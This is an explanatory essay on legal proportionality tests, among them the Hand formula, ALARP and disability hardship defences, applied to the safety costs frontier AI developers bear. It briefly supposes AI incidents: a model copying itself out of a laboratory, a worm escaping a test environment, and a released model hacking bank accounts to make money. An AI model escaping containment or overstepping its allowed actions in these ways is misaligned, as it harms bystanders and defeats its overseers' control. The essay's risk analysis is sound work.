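# Proportionality tests for how much safety cost an AI developer must bear

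## What a proportionality test decides, and one example to try the tests on

A proportionality test is a legal rule that compares the burden of a safety measure with what the measure achieves, and requires the measure only if the burden stays within a stated ratio or limit. Car makers, factory owners, shipping companies and hospitals all work under such rules. The best known in American negligence law is the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm times the size of the loss. British employers work under a stricter test, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires them to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Legislators are now writing similar comparisons into some rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

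The law seldom imposes either no duty to take precautions or an unlimited one. A developer with no duty would pay for every safeguard itself while much of the harm from an incident fell on other people, so it would tend to buy too few. A developer with an unlimited duty could satisfy it only by closing down, because nearly every precaution leaves some risk and a further precaution is nearly always available. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs*, takes an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more predictably lead to deaths that much lower limits would prevent, and the only gain is convenience, yet most people do not think that drivers must go extremely slowly.

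Economists generalise from such cases that reasonable conduct minimises the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, states the rule in pennies: a company keeps spending on precautions until one more penny would prevent less than a penny of expected accident costs. Keating thinks the law should ask for more. Suppose that equipment has fallen on a technician during a television broadcast with a billion viewers, and that colleagues can save the technician's life only by cutting transmission for half an hour. Under the economists' rule, a billion small disappointments might outweigh one life. Keating replies that no amount of disappointment, spread over however many people, adds up to a death. Simons accepts some trading of lives against convenience but not all of it, and notes that on a divided highway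 nearly everyone endangered by fast driving also gains from it. An AI incident could injure people who never used the model, which makes it more like the technician's case than the highway.

Somebody therefore has to choose a stopping point. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that a society cannot answer "How safe is safe enough?" until it has accepted some trade-off between risk and benefit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in routine living. Khlaaf and Myers West find no agreed tolerable level of risk for AI and object that the industry is setting its own. A proportionality test is another way to set that level. It has to specify which costs count, whose costs and benefits count, who must prove them, and at what ratio of costs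 to benefits the developer's duty stops.

### Safety cost and the alignment tax

Safety cost means everything a developer gives up for safety: money, computing power, staff, lost usefulness and delay. Lost usefulness and delay are easy to overlook because no invoice records them. But a model that refuses a legitimate request is worth less to the customer who made it, and a developer that delays a launch by three months loses three months of sales. Negligence law can already count such losses. Simons describes the burden of a precaution as including the benefits a person forgoes by taking it, as well as its tangible price.

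Alignment effort is the part of safety work that aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. A developer also pays for protection against theft of the model, filters that block misuse and staff who watch for incidents, none of which is alignment. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that in AI the word "safety" has become mixed up with alignment, whereas engineers use it to mean that a system does not affect its surroundings in a hazardous way. The engineers' meaning suits a court or regulator better, because the benefit in a proportionality test is the harm prevented, whatever kind of work prevents it.

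AI researchers discuss part of this burden under the name "alignment tax", which means the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 speech by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because the cost includes developer time, extra computing or weaker performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version, to total, where aligning the system makes it useless. Christiano distinguished between getting companies and governments to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it. A proportionality test does the first by making payment compulsory up to a limit, but research that lowers the tax changes how much safety a developer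 can achieve within that limit.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one fit to release. At OpenAI this stage took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, once staff could reuse data and code. Lost performance is the hardest of these to compare with a sum of money, but Leike offers a conversion. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computing power when running to match the unaligned one, the tax is T per cent. Always generating two answers and keeping the better one is therefore a 100 per cent tax. Computing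 power has a market price, so a court could convert this percentage into dollars.

Competition pushes developers to keep the tax low. Leike writes that where several companies sell similar models, even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, and that companies cannot bear large taxes unless somebody enforces the same alignment standards on all of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, argues that alignment methods need a low tax, or there will be an incentive to leave highly capable systems unaligned. A legal duty relieves some of this pressure, at least from rivals who owe the same duty.

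The tax can also be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers gave models a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On one set of tests, the prompt made smaller models significantly worse but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) noticeably better. On another test, the prompt slightly reduced performance, with no clear dependence on size. A developer can't cite cost as a reason to omit a safeguard that has no net cost.

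Any figure for the tax also needs a stated level of safety. If a developer tells a court that alignment lowers performance by 5 per cent, the court still needs to know how safe the resulting model is. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines "alignment burden" as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a given model to a stated safety target. One can estimate it by counting the failures a fixed search finds, by measuring the training data or computing power needed to reach the target, or by measuring the ability the model loses in reaching it. These estimates may disagree because each misses different things.

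### Whose costs, whose proof, and where the duty stops

A precaution can burden people other than the one who takes it. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, imagines a driver who takes a busload of medical staff to a hospital at fifty miles an hour. Slowing to thirty would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it would also delay medical care, a loss of about $480. A court that weighs only the driver's $50 against the $500 would find the driver negligent for not slowing down, while one that also counts the loss to others would compare $530 with $500 and find no negligence. Perry finds that courts have nearly always counted only the defendant's burden, and argues that they should include foreseeable costs to others. The choice could matter a great deal for an AI developer, because the burden of an over-cautious model falls largely on its users. Some of that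 burden returns to the developer as lost sales, so a court that added the users' and the developer's losses in full would count part of them twice.

The benefit side raises the same difficulty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) recasts alignment as the question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, since developers, users and bystanders may want different things from it. A total also doesn't show how harm is spread. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Starr described a scale of values on which one person's disability for a year weighs more than 365 people's disability for a day each, although a plain sum of days would count them as equal.

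Someone must also supply the numbers for the test. American product liability law puts much of this work on the injured party. Henderson and Twerski explain in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that in most design cases the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design was available and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Australian discrimination law instead requires the provider to prove unjustifiable hardship, the defence that an adjustment for a disabled person would burden the provider too heavily. An AI developer usually holds the records of what a safeguard costs and how well it works, so an outsider who must prove both is at a large disadvantage.

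Keating compares three points at which a duty to take precautions can end. The first is where further precaution would cost more than the benefit it brings. The second is where a company has removed every significant risk that it can remove without crippling the activity. The third is where it has removed all significant risks, whatever benefit is lost. Keating defends the two stricter standards for risks of premature death and other injuries that money cannot repair, because compensation after the event cannot make such a risk fair. A legislature can also keep the comparison of cost with benefit but require a measure unless its cost exceeds a set multiple of its benefit. That multiple is the disproportion factor.

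### Marginal and whole-activity tests

Two rules can match on all these points and still compare different things. A marginal test compares the cost of each further safety measure with the risk it removes. A whole-activity test compares the benefits of the whole activity with the risk that remains.

*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, by Weil, reads the Hand formula as a marginal test. Precautions rarely eliminate the chance of injury, so the probability in the formula has to be the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of an accident, not the whole chance. A court could in principle treat giving up the activity as another precaution, and ask whether a particular car trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil writes that courts do not do this in practice and would struggle to value the trip if they tried. Weil quotes an example from the judge and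 legal economist Richard Posner, in which air brakes on a railway might cost more than the accidents they would prevent, yet the best solution might be to move the traffic to safer canals. Posner did not expect courts to make that comparison.

Judges sometimes describe one test while applying the other. *Risk-Utility Balancing in Design Defect Cases* surveyed American appellate decisions and found that courts generally speak of weighing a whole product's risks against its utility. But juries ordinarily weigh only the costs and benefits of the one design feature that the plaintiff says the manufacturer should have adopted.

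A very useful product can pass a whole-activity test by a wide margin even if its developer leaves out a safeguard that costs almost nothing. Under a marginal test, a developer passes once it has adopted every safeguard worth its cost, even if the activity still does more harm than good.

Radiation protection guards against both errors by applying the tests in sequence. Under the principles of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), any decision that changes people's exposure must first do more good than harm. It need not be the best of all alternatives, which would include Posner's canals; the commission regards that search as beyond the job of a radiation authority. The operator must then keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account. Individual dose limits also apply in planned situations other than the treatment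 of patients. Article 5 of a 2013 European directive requires member states to base their radiation protection law on the same three principles.

### Three measures for an invented model

In this invented example, a frontier developer earns $50 billion a year. Each year its model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident that costs $10 billion, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. The developer can adopt three measures, each added to the ones before it.

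| Measure | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the incident | Expected loss avoided | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | falls from 10 to 5 in 10,000 | $5 million | 0.2 |
| B | $8 million | falls from 5 to 3 in 10,000 | $2 million | 4 |
| C | $50 million | falls from 3 to 2 in 10,000 | $1 million | 50 |

Each 1 in 10,000 chance of the loss adds $1 million to the expected loss. A dollar spent on A therefore prevents five dollars of expected loss, a dollar spent on B prevents 25 cents, and a dollar spent on C prevents two cents. With all three in place, the chance of the loss is still 2 in 10,000, and the expected loss is $2 million.

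As a package, the measures cost $59 million and avoid $8 million in expected loss, a ratio of about 7.4, which describes none of them well. A marginal test assesses each measure separately. The measures barely affect the result of a whole-activity test, because the expected loss is $10 million with no measures and $2 million with all three, and both figures are tiny compared with the benefits of a product for which customers pay $50 billion. Comparing costs with the developer's revenue does not distinguish the measures much either, because even C costs only 0.1 per cent of revenue.

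The ratios include only the developer's own costs. Suppose that A also made the model refuse some legitimate requests, at a loss to users of $6 million a year. If that loss were counted, as Perry recommends, A would cost $7 million to avoid $5 million, and its ratio would rise from 0.2 to 1.4. The ratios also depend on the size of the incident. If the incident cost $500 billion instead of $10 billion, with the same probabilities, every ratio would fall by a factor of fifty and C would break even.

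## Court decisions on reasonable care

Negligence law requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances. This duty already covers AI. In the United States, a developer owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Few judges have yet applied the duty to a general-purpose model, so a court hearing an AI case would start from generations of decisions about barges, cricket grounds and bridges.

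### The barge and the Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. The tug *Carroll* came to move a barge at the next pier, and two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines badly. All six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller tore a hole near the *Anna C*'s bottom, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence.

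The tug's side had plainly been careless. The harder question in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) was whether the barge's owner had been careless too, by leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand went through thirteen earlier cases about unattended vessels, found no general rule in them and explained why there could be none. The owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

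B < P × L

Hand put no number on any of the three variables. He reasoned that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that the burden includes more than wages, since a bargee must be free to go ashore at times. In wartime New York, where tugs were constantly shifting barges, he held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether a bargee had to stay overnight, and thought local custom might settle that.

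Hand was therefore using the formula against a victim, the barge's owner, which recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking. Hand thought a bargee would not have prevented the accident, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest about the lines, but would have reduced the loss by calling for help. A developer's monitoring staff do similar work if they can withdraw a misbehaving model within an hour, and a court should credit them with the harm they limit as well as the incidents they prevent.

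### When a whole industry is careless

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had decided whether following common practice excused a defendant. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge of each tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and a prudent master who heard the evening forecast would have taken shelter. Neither master heard it, because their private radios were out of order and the tugs' owner had supplied none.

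In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not providing working radios, even though only one company routinely equipped its coastal tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an adequate set cost little and gave great protection. He wrote that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

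Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe *The T.J. Hooper* as a case in which tugs commonly went without radios. Judge Learned Hand found no custom either way, since some tugs had radios and some did not. He reasoned more narrowly that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. That reasoning could matter a good deal in AI, where only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them adopts an affordable safeguard, an injured person can cite it to argue that the others should have done the same.

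### When a small risk may be ignored

Hand's formula counts even a tiny probability, in proportion to its size. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, at first took a different approach. In August 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Cheetham Hill hit a ball over the fence and struck a Miss Stone, who was standing in the road nearly 100 yards away. Players had hit balls into that road about six times in 38 years. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the Lords found that the cricket club had not been negligent. Lord Porter wrote that an injury must be both foreseeable and probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. Otherwise, he wrote, nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car.

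In the same case, Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, considering only safety, would have thought it right to do nothing (Casebriefs, *Bolton v. Stone*). He did not take into account the difficulty of remedial measures, and said that a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, after a lower court had tried to distinguish it.

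Reid's test could excuse a defendant who ignored a small risk that would have cost nothing to remove. He addressed this problem himself fifteen years after *Bolton*. A ship in Sydney Harbour had leaked furnace oil through a valve that somebody had failed to close, sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire destroyed boats and a wharf. Although such oil would catch fire on water only in very exceptional circumstances, the defendants were in breach, according to the summary in *The Wagon Mound No.2*, because the possible harm was serious and prevention would have cost nothing. Reid reasoned in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (the formal name of the case) that a reasonable person may ignore a far-fetched risk, but neglects a small, real one only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense.

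Much of the argument about AI would be over whether a risk is far-fetched or real. A judge may think it far-fetched that a model could copy itself out of a laboratory until a test or an incident shows that it can happen. After that, the developer needs a reason for doing nothing, and it will struggle to find one if the remedy is cheap.

Australian courts apply a two-step test from a 1980 case, which lawlife's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* summarises. In that case, an inexperienced water-skier became quadriplegic after taking a "deep water" sign to mean that the water in front of it was deep. Under Justice Mason's test, a court first asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk that was not far-fetched or fanciful. If so, it asks how that person would have responded, given the size and probability of the harm, the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of acting, and any conflicting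 responsibilities.

Hand's formula leaves out conflicting responsibilities, which can decide a case. In *New South Wales v Fahy* (2007), the High Court of Australia considered the claim of a police officer who suffered psychiatric injury after her partner left her alone with a badly wounded man. Two judges reasoned that the police service could not sensibly have ordered partners to stay together, because officers at a crime scene have other lawful duties. An AI developer that declined to search its users' conversations for signs of misuse might make a similar argument based on its privacy obligations.

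The judges in *Fahy* also disliked the nickname "Shirt calculus" because it invites people to compare the cost of avoiding one injury with the consequences of that injury. This comparison is a mistake because a court has to judge a precaution by the probability of injury as it stood before the accident. In *Roads and Traffic Authority v Dederer* (2007), another decision of the High Court of Australia, a boy of 14 dived from a bridge into shallow water and was left partly paralysed. Lower courts faulted the authority for not changing the railings, at an estimated cost of $108,072 for one modification and about $150,000 for new fencing. Both sums look small compared with the boy's injury, but young people had been jumping from the bridge for decades without a reported injury, and the High Court found no negligence.

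### The American tests, and the invented developer

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes case law in volumes called Restatements. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts lists the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Hand used the same variables, but the Restatement lists them without his inequality, and the word "primary" leaves room for other factors.

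The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* tests whether a design is defective by comparing it with a reasonable alternative design. For an AI model, the alternative might be the same model with an extra filter. A plaintiff would have to show what the filter prevents and how it affects the product's price and usefulness. A competitor that already sells a model with the filter supplies evidence of both, much as the one tug company with radios did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

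Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the hypothetical developer with the $10 billion incident to adopt Measure A, because it avoids five times as much expected loss as it costs. The developer may omit B and C, which cost more than the expected loss they avoid. It then has a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the incident, and if the incident happens, the victims bear the loss.

Hindsight could easily change the result for C. Its expected benefit was $1 million, but after the incident a jury would see that a company with $50 billion in revenue had declined to spend $50 million and that the victims had lost $10 billion.

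The causation requirement, however, means that a developer could omit a precaution that the formula plainly requires and still win. An injured person must show that the precaution would have prevented the injury, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the plaintiff must show each part of the case is more than 50 per cent likely. Measure A halves the chance of the incident, so without further evidence, the likelihood that it would have prevented this particular incident is exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough. Detailed records of the incident might show whether A would have prevented it, but the developer usually holds those records.

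### Burden, probability and loss for a frontier developer

For a frontier developer, B would be the safety cost of a precaution, P how much the precaution reduces the chance of harm, and L the injury if the harm occurs. How hard these are to estimate depends on the kind of incident, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe three kinds.

In one scenario, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes their test environment and damages millions of machines. The precaution is better containment, an ordinary engineering expense, and the loss is ordinary property damage. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Preventing this may mean restricting what the model can do unsupervised, so the burden of precaution (B) includes forgone work that honest customers would have wanted. In the last, a criminal uses a model without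 reasonably effective safeguards to build a worm, and the court has to estimate what the criminal would have managed without the model.

American courts now tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI developers will find it hard to make that argument, because many have publicly warned of serious misuse. They add that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, so AI developers' liability may vary from state to state.

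Courts count fewer harms in L than people would ordinarily call losses. Negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and property damage. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that the law can deal with harms such as election interference. Suppose that $9 billion of the hypothetical $10 billion loss was profits lost by businesses that suffered no physical damage. If the court excluded those profits from L, measure A would cost $1 million but reduce the expected countable loss by only $500,000, so the formula would no longer require it.

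A developer may also pay less than the full cost of a very large harm, because judges sometimes limit liability they regard as enormous or indeterminate, and no company can pay more than it has.

### Industry custom and published standards

Courts seldom estimate B, P and L from scratch. They look at what similar companies do and what standards bodies recommend. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually considered necessary but not sufficient. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents can therefore acquire legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A plaintiff can cite the framework as evidence of reasonable practice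 even if no statute makes it compulsory.

The framework may be too general for that purpose. Choi observes that it lists broad principles such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and states that experts do not agree on how to measure those principles. Without defined thresholds, it is hard to prove that a company fell below the standard. A developer's own published safety policy may be more specific, and a plaintiff could point to any departure from it, but this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

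Choi suggests that courts might judge AI developers by customary care, as they judge doctors. A doctor who follows an established school of practice is not negligent merely because other schools disagree. Applied to AI, this standard would allow different approaches while methods are changing quickly, require experts to explain industry practice in court, and still treat practices that nobody defends as negligent.

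The proposal gives up much of what *The T.J. Hooper* secured. A few competing companies, each under pressure to release its next model, would set the custom, and a court could not find that they had all lagged. Ordinary reasonable care is not especially harsh on developers anyway. According to Choi, it does not require them to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to establish, so they may have no duty to adopt a promising safeguard that exists only in research papers.

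### The incentive not to investigate

Liability for negligence depends partly on what the defendant knew or ought to have known, which can discourage a developer from looking for danger. Suppose the invented developer has done little testing and honestly believes the yearly chance of the incident is 1 in 10,000. Measure A, which would halve that chance, appears unnecessary because it would avoid only $500,000 of expected loss. A thorough investigation would reveal the true figure of 10 in 10,000. The developer would then have to pay for A, and it would hold a document a plaintiff could use to show it had known of the danger. Publishing the result would help plaintiffs further and might also put rivals on notice.

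The law has a partial answer in the words "ought to have known". In the Sydney Harbour case, liability required only that the ship's engineer ought to have known that the oil could burn. *The T.J. Hooper* goes further, because Hand held the owner liable for lacking a radio, which is a means of learning about dangerous weather rather than a direct protection against it. A court could likewise treat testing a model before release as a precaution with its own B, P and L, and find a developer negligent for skipping it.

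The weather bureau broadcast its forecasts whether or not a tug was listening, but much of the evidence about a new model's dangers will exist only if its developer runs the experiments. A plaintiff who complains of a missing test has to establish what the test would have found, often without access to the version of the model that existed at the time. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore weakest for familiar dangers that outsiders can also study. It remains strong for novel dangers, which society relies heavily on developers to discover. Strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was, would remove the advantage of ignorance about P, the probability of harm, but could still discourage a company from creating evidence that its model caused a harm. A more direct remedy is to give a regulator or independent experts the power to investigate.

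### The chatbot suits of 2025 and 2026

The first prominent cases concern chatbot conversations, and several involve suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Google and the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. A year earlier, by contrast, van der Merwe and colleagues had found that courts mostly declined to call software a product unless it was part of a physical object. The ruling did not decide whether the company had been careless, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

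OpenAI faces similar claims in California. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued the company in state court, alleging negligence and defective design (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Seven more suits followed there that November. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the boy's death and argued that he had misused it. When the Florida case settled, no American court had ruled, in a suit over a death, on whether a chatbot's developer had breached its duty of care.

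In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court came close to the question of how much safety cost an AI developer must bear. A radio host had sued for defamation because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds, one of which was that Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. *Carroll Towing* likewise requires plaintiffs to name a precaution before a court can weigh its burden. The judge also said that faulting OpenAI merely for releasing a system capable of error would amount to strict liability. The ruling gives little indication of how a court would weigh a specific safeguard for vulnerable users, such as ending a conversation about self-harm, if a plaintiff proposed one.

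Settlements may keep the question of what reasonable care requires open for some time. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable injury claims before judgment, and each settlement removes a chance for a court to answer it. The threat of a trial can still change what companies do.

### Flexibility, and the difficulty of estimating P

The best argument for negligence is that it doesn't require a list of dangers in advance. The same duty covers models that a company uses only internally, models that are stolen, and models whose parameters the company publishes. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can judge each case on its facts when a regulator's rules have fallen behind the technology, and that an industry may find many courts harder to capture than a single agency. Negligence also lets a developer defend a risk by pointing to the benefits a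 precaution would have prevented, which matters because AI has many beneficial uses.

The weak point of the Hand formula is P, the probability of harm. The judges in *Bolton v Stone* had a record of 38 years of cricket, and those in *Dederer* had a record of decades of young people jumping off a bridge. A frontier model may be on sale for only months before its successor replaces it, and the worst feared incidents have never happened. Expert witnesses can disagree about the probability of such an incident by a factor of a hundred, and judges and juries have no good way to choose between them.

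How much this matters depends on the precaution. Measure A avoids expected harm worth five times its cost, so the court can overestimate the probabilities fivefold and still be right to require it. If the true probabilities are a tenth of those in the table, A avoids only $500,000 and fails. If they are ten times higher, B avoids $20 million for its $8 million and becomes compulsory, while C still fails. Where a precaution costs almost nothing, as in Sydney Harbour, a court hardly needs to estimate P. It needs a good estimate when an expensive safeguard protects against a rare disaster, and for AI the evidence is weakest in those cases.

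## Decisions on unjustifiable hardship and undue burden

Disability law also makes companies spend money, up to a limit, for other people's benefit, but it rarely requires an estimate of P. A blind person who cannot read a website is certain to gain from a readable one, and an expert can check whether a change makes it readable. The parties mostly dispute how much the change costs and whether the company can bear it.

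### The Australian defence

Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 prohibits discrimination against disabled people in employment, services and other areas of public life. A company can discriminate by failing to make a reasonable adjustment. Under the text that the Australian Government (2026) publishes, every adjustment counts as reasonable unless it would impose unjustifiable hardship on whoever has to make it. Section 11 requires a court to consider all relevant circumstances, including:

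- the benefit or detriment to anyone concerned, including the community
- the effect of the disability
- the finances of the party claiming hardship, and the estimated expense
- the financial and other help available to that party
- any action plan against discrimination that it has lodged with the Australian Human Rights Commission.

Section 11 gives these factors no order or weight. A court may compare cost with benefit, as Judge Learned Hand did, but it must also consider the company's finances, which his formula does not include. The party claiming hardship must prove it.

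Many cases never reach that proof. Under the majority judgment in *Sklavos*, a person alleging direct discrimination must show that the disability was the reason for refusing the adjustment. Australia's Attorney-General's Department points out that the reason is often cost or inconvenience, so the duty to adjust now applies only in very limited circumstances.

### A website developer pleads cost

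Bruce Maguire, who was blind from birth, used the internet through a braille display. In June 1999 he complained to the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission that he could not use the official website of the Sydney Olympics. When the commission heard the case in August 2000, five weeks before the Games, three complaints remained. Some images and image links had no text description for his equipment to convert into braille. He could not follow a link from the schedule to the index of sports, and he would not be able to read the results tables planned for the Games.

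The Sydney Organising Committee for the Olympic Games (SOCOG) denied discrimination and argued that fixing the site would in any case be an unjustifiable hardship. William Carter, the commissioner who heard the case, set out both sides' estimates in *Sydney Olympics 2000 Website Accessibility Decision* (2000).

| | SOCOG's estimate | Maguire's experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for results | 1,295 | 357 for 28 of the 37 sports |
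| Time to fix each template | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Work required | 368 working days for one person | 4 weeks for one developer and 5 to 10 assistants |
| New infrastructure | A$2.2 million | none |

The two sides' estimates of total labour were closer than their estimates of time per template, which differed twelvefold. Maguire's side estimated four weeks' work by six to eleven people, or 120 to 220 working days, which is a third to three fifths of SOCOG's figure. They disagreed much more about whether SOCOG needed A$2.2 million of new infrastructure and whether a team could finish before the Games ended. One of Maguire's experts, Ms Treviranus of the University of Toronto, added that making the site fully accessible would have taken less than 1 per cent of its development time if SOCOG had considered accessibility from the start.

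Carter preferred the evidence of Maguire's experts. Treviranus chaired a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the international accessibility guidelines, and her colleague Mr Worthington had been the Australian defence department's first webmaster. Both had studied the problem for months, while SOCOG had hired its two experts only days before the hearing. Those two relied on figures from SOCOG's chief information officer and from an employee of its contractor, IBM. Neither man gave evidence. The only support for the figures was an unsworn letter from IBM, dated the last day of the hearing, which Maguire's lawyers had no chance to test.

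SOCOG had also withheld the technical details that Maguire's lawyers requested in March. It did not claim they were commercially sensitive until four days before the hearing, and Carter replied that the commission could have devised a way to protect them. Without the details, Maguire's experts had to rely partly on assumptions, but Carter did not fault them for this.

Under section 11, Carter found that an accessible site would greatly benefit Maguire and other people with impaired vision. He could not calculate the cost precisely, but thought it modest for a major agency with government funding. He concluded that SOCOG had never seriously considered the issue.

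He also considered whether SOCOG's figures might be right and the Games now too close. In his view, a party cannot use its own delay to prove hardship. SOCOG could have addressed the question when it planned the site, when the complaint arrived, or when the commission gave notice in February 2000 that it would resume its inquiry. SOCOG also could not shift responsibility to IBM, because SOCOG controlled the site.

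Carter ordered SOCOG to fix all three defects by 15 September, the day the Games began. PIAC, the public interest law centre that represented Maguire, protested that SOCOG planned to ignore the order. SOCOG did ignore it and had to pay $20,000, according to Caslon Analytics' *Accessibility guide*. That is less than 1 per cent of what SOCOG said the infrastructure alone would cost, so by its own figures it saved money by disobeying.

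When Carter decided the case, section 11 did not specify who had to prove hardship. Parliament later put that burden expressly on the party claiming hardship, according to Bright Law's *Disability Discrimination amendment*. The government is considering further changes in a review that was still under way in October 2026, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Disability Discrimination Act Review* (2025). One option would require the party claiming hardship to document what it considered, including any alternatives. Another would define hardship as unjustifiable only when the cost and detriment outweigh the benefit, which would bring the Australian test closer to Hand's.

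### Undue hardship in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act excuses an employer from accommodating a disabled worker if it can show "undue hardship". The U.S. Code (2022) defines this as significant difficulty or expense, assessed using factors such as the cost of the accommodation and the employer's financial resources. If the employer belongs to a larger organisation, that organisation's assets count too, according to CTAS, an advisory service for county governments in Tennessee. An AI laboratory owned by a large technology company could not claim undue hardship under such a rule merely because its own accounts showed a loss.

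An employer cannot create undue hardship by budgeting too little for accommodations. In *Searls v. Johns Hopkins Hospital*, a nurse needed a full-time interpreter whose salary would have been twice her own. Bloomberg Law's *Job Accommodations Usually Cheap, but Cost Limits Untested* reports that the judge rejected the hospital's argument about cost and considered its overall budget relevant, but not its accommodations budget. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not refuse a safeguard on the ground that its safety team had spent its budget.

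American authorities disagree about whether the benefit of an accommodation matters. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act in workplaces, holds that hardship depends on the employer's resources, not on a cost-benefit analysis. Its *Enforcement Guidance* notes that in 1990 the House of Representatives defeated an amendment that would have presumed hardship whenever an accommodation cost more than 10 per cent of the worker's salary.

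Some courts have compared costs with benefits. In *Vande Zande* (1995), a case partly about access to a sink, a federal appeals court reasoned that even a very wealthy employer need not spend enormous sums on a trivial improvement. The UNC School of Government explains that under this approach the worker must first show that the accommodation is effective and that its benefit is proportional to its cost. The employer can then try to prove that the cost is excessive. The legal scholar Sunstein criticised the court for ignoring stigma and humiliation when it weighed costs against benefits.

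For decades, American employers had a much easier defence when workers asked for religious accommodation. The Supreme Court wrote in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977) that an airline need not bear "more than a de minimis cost", or a trifling one, to give an employee Saturdays off. Schuchman notes that one accommodation the court rejected would have cost the airline only $150 over three months. In 2021 an appeals court held that helping employees swap shifts would be an undue hardship for Walmart, which made more than $11 billion a year in profit.

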